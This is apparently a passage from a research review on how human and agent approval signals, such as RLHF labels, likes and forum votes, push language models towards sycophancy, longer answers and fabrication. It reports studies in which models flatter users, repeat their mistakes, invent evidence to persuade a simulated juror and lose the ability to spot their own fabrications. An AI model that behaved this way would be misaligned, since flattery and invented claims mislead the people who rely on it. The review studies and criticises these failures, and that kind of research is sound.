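Preference labels, the choices between pairs of answers used in RLHF, are approval that developers collect on purpose, while likes and shares are a by-product of people using a platform. Because developers train models on these labels, researchers can trace a preference from the raters to the finished model, which they can't yet do for votes on Moltbook.

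### How a small preference becomes a score gap

A developer fits a reward model by adjusting its scores to reduce

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all labelled pairs. For a given pair, this loss is lowest when the difference between the two scores equals the log-odds of the raters' choice. If raters split evenly, the scores are equal. If 56% of them choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user, the agreeing answer ends up ahead by log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24.

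Shapira and colleagues point out that only mixed pairs like this one can create a score gap between answers that agree and answers that correct. Choices between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, can't raise one group's scores above the other's.

RLHF then increases the effect. If the answers score equally in other respects, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.24β), where β is the optimisation pressure. Agreement that starts at 20% of answers rises to 24% at β = 1, 46% at β = 5 and 74% at β = 10.

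### Evidence that raters reward agreement

The 56% figure is roughly the highest that Sharma, Tong and colleagues found for any single feature of an answer in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on these features predicted the raters' choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

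The same team wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used to train Claude 2. The sycophantic answers were deliberately persuasive, each the best of 4,096 attempts, and they beat a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually won, but it lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers also mostly preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably on harder topics. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions, so users who did might have chosen the sycophantic answers more often.

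During reinforcement learning with such a reward model, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to what users liked and repeated their mistakes. But best-of-N selection with the same reward model made an earlier Claude repeat users' mistakes less often.

Shapira and colleagues measured the score gap between agreeing and correcting answers. For each prompt containing a user's guess or challenge, they generated 64 of each and scored them with three open reward models trained on human labels. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. The sign of the gap predicted the effect of best-of-N selection. A public model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

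That percentage is uncertain. The instruction to agree may also have made those answers warmer or more assertive, and the comparison didn't control for length or tone. At least one prompt, which asks for a favourite colour and suggests blue, has no error to correct. The reward models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Even so, answers that corrected the user scored higher on most prompts, so these reward models favour agreement only in some situations.

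### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up is the closest human equivalent to an upvote on Moltbook, since the user reacts to one answer without comparing it with another.

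According to OpenAI, the thumbs data and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In a hypothetical case, the main signal scores flattering answers 0.3 lower than other answers, and the thumbs data scores them 0.5 higher. If the thumbs data makes up 20% of the total reward and the main signal the rest, flattering answers score 0.14 lower overall. At 50%, they score 0.10 higher. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no test of each change alone, so the effect of the thumbs data by itself is unknown.

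Testing before release missed the problem, partly because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The results of its other automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. The user trial measured approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, much as training had, so a model that had learned to please was likely to pass.

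OpenAI first changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and said behavioural problems could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Moltbook's votes are almost entirely short-term feedback, since posts receive nearly all their early upvotes within a day.

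### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference labels may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested saved copies of three small open models after each stage of training. On three sycophancy tests, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

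One of the three tests was SycEval, in which a user disputes a correct answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found confounds in SycEval's templates, although the models it tested did give in to rebuttals of every strength. Leaving SycEval out changes the result little, with preference training raising sycophancy in three of the six remaining comparisons.

A more serious limitation is that models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human raters' tastes may have entered through it. The preference labels weren't purely human either. For Tülu 3, one of the three models, they came mainly from GPT-4o. The study is therefore better evidence about when a new model becomes sycophantic than about whether human approval originally caused the sycophancy.

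Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training text. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In all three model families, preferred answers activated it more than rejected ones, so the labels leaned towards sycophancy. But the four highest-scoring datasets were all for fine-tuning. The Stanford Human Preferences data, made up of Reddit comments, scored lower than both the fine-tuning and the preference data. A forum written by agents that sound like assistants would probably be more sycophantic than Reddit even before anyone filtered it.

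The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence suggesting a wrong answer. Models that had only been pretrained already moved towards the suggestion, and moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. They largely kept a stated answer when the user merely objected, but every model with later training gave up its answers more often. Tülu 3 did this most after fine-tuning, and preference training reduced the tendency.

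### Current models

Severe sycophancy varies widely among 2026 models. *FIGS* (2026) tested models in multi-turn conversations and graded each failure by severity. The percentages below come from its counts for about 390 conversations per model.

| Model | Any sycophancy failure | Severe failure | Any failure with a factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 21% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 54% | 13% | 7% |
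| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 8% | 7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27% | 3% | 3% |

The factual prompt removed nearly all severe failures, so these models can avoid sycophancy but often don't by default.

Newer models aren't reliably less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Gemini rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. The rise was statistically clear but small. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend over time.

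Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether people want more sycophancy. Their 1,500 participants made decisions with a standard chatbot, one told to be more sycophantic, or none. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination, and the more sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. Users found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one. Approval may therefore rise with mild agreement and fall with heavy flattery. If so, filtering by approval would favour text that mildly agrees with the reader.

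### Length, formatting and tone

The clearest preference in public votes is for longer answers. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length and formatting to the regression that ranks the models. Length was by far the strongest style factor. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

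*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a 2025 update by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, put the length coefficient at 0.238. An extra unit of length on the regression's normalised scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. The coefficients for headings, lists and bold type were between 0.01 and 0.03. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the raw votes, but the coefficient for very positive tone was only 0.029. Most of the raw advantage probably came from length, or from which models tend to write cheerfully.

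Lists appear to matter more to raters when the analysis doesn't adjust for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 labelled pairs used to train reward models. Raters chose the answer structured as a list 65.5% of the time when the other wasn't, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The answers with lists may simply have been longer or more thorough. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for length and a slight one for positive tone in another set of labels.

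Reward models can exaggerate such tastes. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to make them vaguer or add jargon, then compared the choices of reward models with those of people. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, and chose the vague and jargon-filled versions more often than people did. A richness score built from preference labels could have the same bias, since vague text covers many topics and jargon sounds expert.

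Removing a length bias can also make reward models less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which balancing the length of training answers made reward models worse at predicting raters' choices overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where raters had favoured the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models trained on data meant to remove the length bias preferred short wrong answers to correct ones. Length is partly a sign of quality, so removing all credit for it discards useful information.

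There is less evidence on confident tone. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in 2023 that raters noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers, which would give confidently worded mistakes an advantage. Yao and colleagues found that later training increased a model's preference for its own answer over the runner-up by a factor of about two to twenty, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. But this preference is measured from the probabilities a model assigns, and a model can assign an answer a probability near 100% while wording it cautiously.

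### Does approval also improve accuracy?

Preference training has made models more useful, and selecting text by approval might do the same. Sharma and colleagues found that raters reward truthfulness as well as agreement, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the standard chatbot improved accuracy on tasks with correct answers by 0.12 standard deviations, despite its sycophancy.

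But better average performance can hide a new fault. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes training open models on about 260,000 preference pairs. General performance rose and overall sycophancy hardly changed, but the models began to praise users for nonsensical, pseudo-profound questions about physics. They also supplied many more web links, most of them invented, on sensitive topics. Moltbook has discussions of quantum consciousness, so a developer who checked only average sycophancy could miss the topics where it is most likely to grow.

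The benefit also depends on what raters know. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of 4,096 mostly sycophantic answers about the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced this to about 25%. Agents voting on a forum usually aren't told to check claims and have no correct answer to compare them with, so their votes may reward accuracy less than human labels do, leaving less to offset the reward for agreement.

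### When the approving reader is an agent

On a forum, an agent can agree with the post it answers, the rest of the thread, or what the community already believes, rather than with a single user. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that labels favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the answer's mistake. Forums are similar because agents can vote on replies that support their own views. On Moltbook, however, hardly any comments receive votes, so posts that fit the community's views can gain more from voting than agreeable replies can.

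Existing experiments show that models follow one another, though few test whether models reward agreement. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, a 2025 study by Binwei Yao and colleagues, found that agents in a debate often stopped disagreeing before they reached the right answer, and that such groups could do worse than a single agent. Yao, Parihar and colleagues found that mentioning an answer option without endorsing it moved models at least half as far as a professor's recommendation did. An early mistake in a thread could therefore influence later comments even if nobody votes for it.

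The closest evidence on approval comes from models used as judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote neutral answers to flatter a user's opinion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering versions about 75–85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time. The answers flattered a user rather than the models, so the models might respond differently to praise of their own posts.

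The next table converts these preferences into score gaps, then shows how common a trait that starts at 20% would become after one round of choosing among many candidates. It assumes the texts are otherwise equally appealing.

| Preference | Win rate | Score gap | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, flattering rewrites (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | about 50% | 0 | 20% |
| Human raters, agreement with the user (Sharma and colleagues) | up to 56% | 0.24 | 24% |
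| Human voters, very positive over neutral tone (Chen and colleagues) | 64% | 0.56 | 31% |
| Human raters, lists over prose (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | 66% | 0.64 | 32% |
| Model judges, flattering rewrites (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | about 80% | 1.39 | 50% |

The figure in the last row is a reasonable warning about using a model as a grader, but it is probably too high for upvotes, because an agent on Moltbook can upvote both texts or neither. Moltbook posts with more disagreement in their comments also had slightly more upvotes, which gives no sign that voters there strongly prefer harmony. The logs of Usman and Williamson's simulated forum could show more directly whether agents give more likes to posts that share their view.

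## Training experiments: text selected for popularity or by an audience

Some researchers have trained models on text that an audience liked and then tested those models. None used votes that agents cast on a forum. The closest substitutes are tweets that were popular with people and messages that a simulated audience preferred.

### Popular tweets against ignored ones

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, drew two sets of text from a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023. One set contained tweets of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, and the other contained tweets of more than 100 tokens with no reactions. Each set had 1.22 million tokens, so there were more than 40,000 popular tweets and at most about 12,000 ignored ones.

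The researchers gave four small open models three passes of continual pretraining on one of these sets or on a mixture, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 general instructions so that they would still follow requests. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four.

| Share of popular tweets | Reasoning | Long context | Harmful compliance | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Agreeableness |
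|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 75.6 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 39.7 | 75.3 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 21.8 | 39.3 | 75.0 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 24.0 | 29.4 | 68.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 28.3 | 74.1 | 66.8 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 47.0 | 75.7 | 64.3 |

The reasoning score is the model's accuracy on grade-school science questions when prompted to think step by step. In the long-context test, the model must find and combine items hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text. GPT-4o scored harmful compliance by rating the model's responses to dangerous requests, and a higher score is worse. The personality scores come from TRAIT, a test in which the model chooses what to do in everyday scenarios that GPT-4 wrote from human personality questionnaires.

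Reasoning scores fell steadily as the share of popular tweets rose. Compliance with harmful requests jumped somewhere between a 20% and a 50% share, then stayed level. At 20%, no score differed by more than a point from training on ignored tweets alone. That is reassuring for a developer who mixes a little forum text into a much larger corpus, but not for one who fine-tunes only on top posts.

The other models lost less. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 83.5 on reasoning after training on popular tweets and 88.0 after training on ignored ones, and its harmful compliance was almost the same either way. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters lost about five points on the science questions when answering directly. The researchers compared it only with the same model before training, so part of that loss could come from training on tweets of any kind, popular or not.

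The size of the damage also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. With a tenth of the learning rate, the gap in long-context scores between models trained on popular tweets and models trained on ignored ones shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

### Popularity or brevity

The popular tweets were also short, and training on short text could easily teach a model to write short answers. Xing and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3 8B again on sets chosen by popularity alone or by length alone. They also trained it on random tweets, ordinary web pages from the public corpus C4, and tweets that GPT-4o-mini had sorted by quality.

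| Training text | Reasoning | Long context | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored tweets, any length | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Popular tweets, any length | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Long tweets, any popularity | 75.2 | 90.1 | 61.2 |
| Short tweets, any popularity | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Tweets rated high-quality | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
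| Tweets rated junk | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |

Training on text selected only for popularity lowered the reasoning score from 70.7 to 54.1, a bigger drop than training on text selected for brevity caused. This is the best evidence so far that selecting by popularity changes a model in ways that text length can't explain.

A developer, however, chooses between popular text and unselected text, so the more relevant comparison is with random tweets. Training on popular tweets instead of random ones lowered scores by 12.7 points on reasoning and 6.2 points on long context. These losses are smaller than those measured against ignored tweets, but still substantial.

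The safety scores are harder to interpret. Training on random tweets made the model more compliant with harmful requests than training on either popular or ignored tweets did. A random sample contains both groups and everything in between, so its score should normally fall between theirs. Training on tweets with a moderate number of reactions might make the model the most compliant, but more likely, the score varies by ten points or more between training runs. If so, the 6.4-point difference between popular and ignored tweets may be due to chance, though the 28.6-point difference between short and long tweets probably isn't.

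### What happened to the reasoning

Much of the lost accuracy came from answers given without any reasoning, despite the prompt to think step by step. The model trained on short, popular tweets got 501 of 1,172 science questions wrong, about 375 of them without reasoning. The model trained on short tweets of any popularity got 402 wrong, about 120 of them without reasoning. Wrong answers that did include reasoning were less common after training on popular tweets, at about 126 compared with 282.

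When the test asked for a direct answer, scores after training on short, popular tweets and after training on long, ignored ones differed by only 4.6 points, against 14.9 with step-by-step prompting. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge and picked up a tendency to answer at once. That tendency is a disposition, and a model could learn it from a forum if the most upvoted posts assert conclusions without working through them. Votes on Moltbook might have the opposite effect, because longer posts there are more likely to get a reaction.

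Xing and colleagues also found that short, popular tweets were three times as negative in sentiment as long, ignored ones, somewhat more toxic, and four times as likely to use words such as "I" and "me". The short, popular tweets contained fewer duplicates, so repetition doesn't explain the damage.

### The personality scores

The rise in the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 75.7 is the study's most alarming result, but also one of its weakest. Training on long tweets that nobody had reacted to produced about half of that increase, raising the score to 39.7. Training on equal amounts of popular and ignored tweets led to a lower score than training on ignored tweets alone.

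The result also comes almost entirely from one model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the score was 1.1 after training on popular tweets and 0.3 after training on ignored ones. In Qwen3 4B, it fell from 21.5 to about 2 or less after training on either kind. The score is a poor guide to the effect of popularity because it moves this much in both directions regardless of which tweets are used.

TRAIT is better than a plain questionnaire because its questions are about what the model would do in a situation, not how it would describe itself. But picking an option in a multiple-choice test differs from behaving that way over a long task. The ablation covered only reasoning, long context and harmful compliance, so there is no evidence that popularity alone changed any personality score.

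The evidence is slightly stronger for narcissism. Three models scored higher on it after training on short, popular tweets than after training on long, unpopular ones: Llama (47.0 against 21.9), Qwen 2.5 0.5B (30.0 against 19.9) and Qwen3 4B (19.9 against 12.0). Qwen 2.5 7B did not. Popular tweets use "I" more, which might explain the difference.

### Selecting by quality instead

The quality filter is the closest thing in these experiments to a richness score. GPT-4o-mini labelled a tweet high-quality if it was accurate, showed thoughtful analysis or insight, and was clearly reasoned, and junk if it was sensational, superficial or misleading. The model could judge accuracy only from its own knowledge. Its labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time and were only weakly related to popularity.

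Training on tweets labeled high-quality barely changed reasoning and long-context scores. Junk tweets did little harm once a fifth of the mixture was high-quality. Selecting tweets by quality label preserved ability clearly better than selecting them by popularity.

The quality labels did not help with safety. Harmful compliance rose from 61.4 to about 84 whether the tweets were labeled high or low quality, and the psychopathy score rose to 25.8 even on the high-quality tweets. So a developer who filtered a forum for thoughtful-looking posts could get a model that reasons as well as before but refuses fewer harmful requests. This is partly because further training on almost any raw text weakens earlier safety training. After training on web pages, for instance, harmful compliance was 75.2.

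### Attempts to undo the damage

Xing and colleagues tried several ways to repair the Llama model they had trained only on short, popular tweets. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, it made more mistakes. Six rounds of critiques from GPT-4o-mini brought the rate of skipped reasoning close to normal, but the critiques also supplied some of the logic and facts.

Increasing the instruction examples from 5,000 to about 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the popular tweets, only partly repaired the models. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points short on reasoning, 9 points short on long context and 17.4 points worse on harmful compliance. Further pretraining on clean web pages, or on the long, ignored tweets, helped less than the instruction training did.

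The damage may not be permanent. The instructions came from Alpaca, a 2023 collection of mostly short answers, which were unlikely to restore long reasoning. A commercial developer would follow pretraining with far more fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on problems where working through the steps helps. Nobody has tested whether a habit learned from popular text survives that additional training.

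The corpus was small, with about as much text as the top 5% of the posts that Brach and colleagues collected from Moltbook. Still, a developer might well use that amount for fine-tuning.

### A simulated audience that picks the training text

In the tweet experiment, people had chosen among texts by other people. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a model wrote the texts, an audience chose among them, and the same model was trained on the choices, which is one round of the curated loop. The model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, and each time it was instructed to stay faithful to the source.

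For each task, the model wrote two versions for each of 1,024 sources. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character wrote its thoughts about both versions and voted for one, and the version with more votes won.

A majority vote among 20 characters selects more strongly for a trait than a single rater would. If each character independently favoured the trait 56% of the time, the majority would favour it about 70% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini played all 20, so their votes were probably far from independent, and a bias peculiar to that model could have decided many contests. The same may be true of a forum where most agents run on a few models.

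El and Zou compared two ways of learning from the choices. *Rejection fine-tuning* discards the losing version and trains the model to reproduce the winner m\*, including the reasoning it wrote beforehand, from the source a:

L₁ = −log p(m\* | a).

*Text feedback* adds a second task, which is to predict what each of the 20 characters thought about the two versions:

L₂ = L₁ − λ·Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂),

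where tᵢ is the written reaction of character i and λ, the weight of the second task, was 1. Rejection fine-tuning resembles filtering posts by votes. Text feedback is more like training on whole threads, with the comments included.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, then had them write from 1,024 new sources per task. GPT-4o checked the texts for five kinds of harm. The researchers repeated everything with a second audience, whose members had no biographies and were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. The percentages in the middle columns are shares of all texts written for the first audience.

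| Harm | Model | Before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Relative change, text feedback | Relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented numbers, news posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +189% | +77% |
| Invented numbers, news posts | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | −29% | −3% |
| Invented numbers, speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +27% | +8% |
| Invented numbers, speeches | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +26% | +2% |
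| Populist language, speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | +12% | +22% |
| Populist language, speeches | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | +8% | +17% |
| Misleading sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +40% | +6% |
| Misleading sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +14% | +47% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | +16% | −4% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% | +40% | +2% |

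The paper's abstract reports a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which makes the tradeoff look more lopsided than it is. The engagement gain is in percentage points. Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's posts, where a tie would be 50%. The disinformation figure is a relative increase, equal to a rise of 3.1 percentage points. The paper also defines disinformation narrowly, as any number or statistic that the source doesn't contain. In one example, the model reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article had said at least 78.

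### How much of this is due to the audience

Most of these harms were rare, so the relative changes are based on very few texts. Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by 40%, from about nine to 13. Its news posts containing invented numbers increased from 17 to 49.

The untrained models show how much these rates vary by chance, because the audience can't affect a model that hasn't learned from it. Before training, Qwen invented numbers in 1.66% of news posts in the test with the first audience and 2.70% in the test with the second. After training with text feedback, the rate was 4.79% in both tests, so that increase looks real. After rejection fine-tuning, it was 3.97% with one audience and 2.38% with the other, which is much weaker evidence of an increase. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in one test, but its untrained rate in the other was 5.86%, so the fall could be noise.

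Selection alone can't easily explain Qwen's increase either. Pairwise choice can at most double a trait's share, and if posts with invented numbers won 60% of their comparisons, their share would grow from 1.66% to only about 2.0%. The increase may have been larger because the audience preferred posts with concrete details. The model may have learned to include more figures and made some up when the article contained none. A forum that rewards specific detail could teach a model to fabricate in the same way, even if its most popular posts were all true.

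Fine-tuning itself may also have caused some of the harm, whichever version had won. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen versions. The second audience offers a partial check, because the fine-tuning was the same and only the choices differed. Invented numbers in speeches and unsafe encouragement rose with the first audience but barely changed, on average, with the second, which suggests that the choices matter.

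The most consistent result was a rise in populist language, which occurred for both models, both training methods and both audiences, and was common enough to measure well. The test looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". In one example, from either Qwen or Llama, the speech called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution" before training and attacked the "radical progressive left" afterwards. Misleading sales pitches also rose in all eight comparisons, though they were very rare to begin with.

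El and Zou checked with real people whether the training had made the text more appealing. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after training with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. Their significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, but each product accounts for about 19 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger. Participants saw the pitches without the product descriptions, so the check can't show whether people would have rewarded false claims. El and Zou suggest that real users, who have information missing from the simulation, might penalise fabrication.

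### Likes and karma from real people

Unlike El and Zou's experiment, one by Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) compares training on popular text with training on randomly selected text. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on 4,000 YouTube comments from the most-liked 10% and another on 4,000 randomly selected comments. Both models then wrote 1,100 comments on videos that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

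The researchers estimated how many likes each new comment would get from the likes on the most similar real comment, because no one had voted on the new ones. The model trained on popular comments averaged an estimated 7.25 likes, and the other model averaged 2.20. Using the two most similar comments instead of one gave 4.88 and 2.07. The first model's comments resembled real comments less closely, so its estimates are less certain. Still, the difference suggests that even a few thousand examples can move a model towards text that people like.

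The experiment measured popularity rather than the model's dispositions, but the surrounding data gives some idea of what the model would have learned. Among 2.7 million comments, emotional ones got more likes, while informative ones got more replies. Length also helped predict popularity. A small Portuguese language model picked the more popular of two random comments 86% of the time, but only 71% when their lengths were similar.

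In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) used Reddit votes as a reward. They trained a reward model with about a billion parameters on 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities, labelling a comment a success if its score was at least 40% of its parent comment's. It classified 71% of unseen comments correctly. They then used the reward model to train six open models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. They trained one version of each model on ordinary chatbot requests and the other on Reddit conversations.

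Truthfulness fell in every condition, even when models were trained only on chatbot requests, with no Reddit comments. Scott and Roberts conclude that the votes themselves conflict with accuracy. That is plausible, but they did not test a reward unrelated to votes, and reinforcement learning on any weak reward model might lower truthfulness. Brach and colleagues found a similar decline after fine-tuning on unselected Moltbook posts and on Reddit text, so imitating social media can also lower truthfulness.

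The other effects were mixed. Scores for recognising humour rose in every model, but at best from 0.498 to 0.527 on a test where guessing scores about 0.5. Toxicity usually fell when the models practised on chatbot requests, for instance from 0.068 to 0.038 in Falcon 7B, which fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that Reddit users slightly penalise toxicity. However, it rose to 0.078 when Falcon 7B practised on Reddit conversations. Sycophancy also depended on the setup.

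A reward model that was also given the community and time of posting predicted karma better, but training on it gave worse results. Where and when a comment appeared helps explain its votes but gives no information about how to write a good one.

### Training against a listener

The strongest evidence on fabrication comes from a later experiment with much heavier optimisation. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a model played the prosecutor in 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another model played a juror and reported its belief in the defendant's guilt, from 0 to 1, after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Because each case came with a fixed list of evidence, a separate check could identify claims with no basis in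 that list.

After 100 steps of reinforcement learning with a sceptical juror, the average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. A model with 8 billion parameters changed in the same way. Both models also invented more claims when playing an estate agent and a nutritionist, roles they hadn't trained for.

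The researchers labelled 8,800 arguments for their use of 42 persuasion strategies and correlated each strategy with the juror's final belief, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. This is very close to measuring a score gap. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure to "update your belief" had some of the strongest positive correlations, and they were also the strategies that training increased most. Honest strategies such as logical argument had positive correlations too. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest strategies, so the model could learn whichever were easiest.

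As training progressed, the model became worse at identifying its own fabrications when asked, and worse still when asked in the middle of the trial. Extra training made it almost perfect at identifying them but hardly reduced the number of misleading or coercive strategies it used. Listing forbidden strategies in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded. A direct penalty for each forbidden strategy cut their number by more than half but made the model considerably less persuasive. The penalty worked better against coercion than against distortion.

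This is a much harsher test than filtering a forum, because the prosecutor practised against one juror again and again, whereas a filter selects once from text that agents wrote for many purposes. A jury trial also rewards changing someone's mind, while a Moltbook post can earn upvotes by saying what its readers already think. The result is a better guide to what would happen if a developer trained a model for a long time against a reward model built from votes than to what filtering would do.

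### Where the experiments agree and clash

| Experiment | Who or what chooses | Trained models compared with | False or invented claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | Twitter users | Models trained on ignored or random tweets | No separate test |
| Dong and colleagues | YouTube users | A model trained on random comments | No test |
| El and Zou | 20 simulated characters | Untrained models | Up in Qwen, mixed in Llama |
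| Scott and Roberts | Predicted votes of Reddit users | Untrained models | Truthfulness down |
| Wei, Desai and colleagues | One simulated juror | Untrained models | Up more than fourfold |

Three audiences, two simulated and one human, pushed models towards making more false statements. Llama's news posts are the main exception. Llama invented numbers far more often than Qwen to begin with, so the two versions an audience chose between often both contained invented numbers, and the choice may have done less to reward the habit.

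The three experiments that tested for fabrication compared their trained models only with untrained ones (see the comparison column). The two that trained a second model on unselected text didn't test for fabrication. This weakens the case that approval leads to fabrication, which depends more on the courtroom correlations and on differences between El and Zou's audiences than on a direct comparison of selected and unselected text.

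The experiments had mixed results on hostility. Popular tweets were more toxic than ignored ones, and campaign speeches became more combative, but the Reddit reward often made models less toxic. This may be partly because the popularity count for tweets combined likes with shares and replies, which tend to reward hostility more than likes do. Moltbook's upvotes resemble Reddit's, so selection there seems less likely to produce hostility than fabrication.

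Only Scott and Roberts measured sycophancy in this work, though it is the trait most linked to human preference labels, and their result varied with the setup. El and Zou's characters judged finished texts and never stated an opinion for the model to agree with, so the model had little chance to learn flattery.

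## Training experiments: agent-written text and text about AI

People wrote the tweets and comments in most of the experiments described so far, and few of those texts were about AI. On a forum of agents, language models write most of the text, and they write about themselves more than any other subject. Both differences could affect a model trained on the forum, regardless of how the agents vote.

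### Fine-tuning on Moltbook posts

Brach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model from 2024, on the titles and bodies of all 232,000 posts in their dataset. They used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the model's own parameters and training a small set of added ones. They trained at three strengths, using one, two or three passes over the posts and more added parameters each time. As a control, they repeated every run on the same number of Reddit posts.

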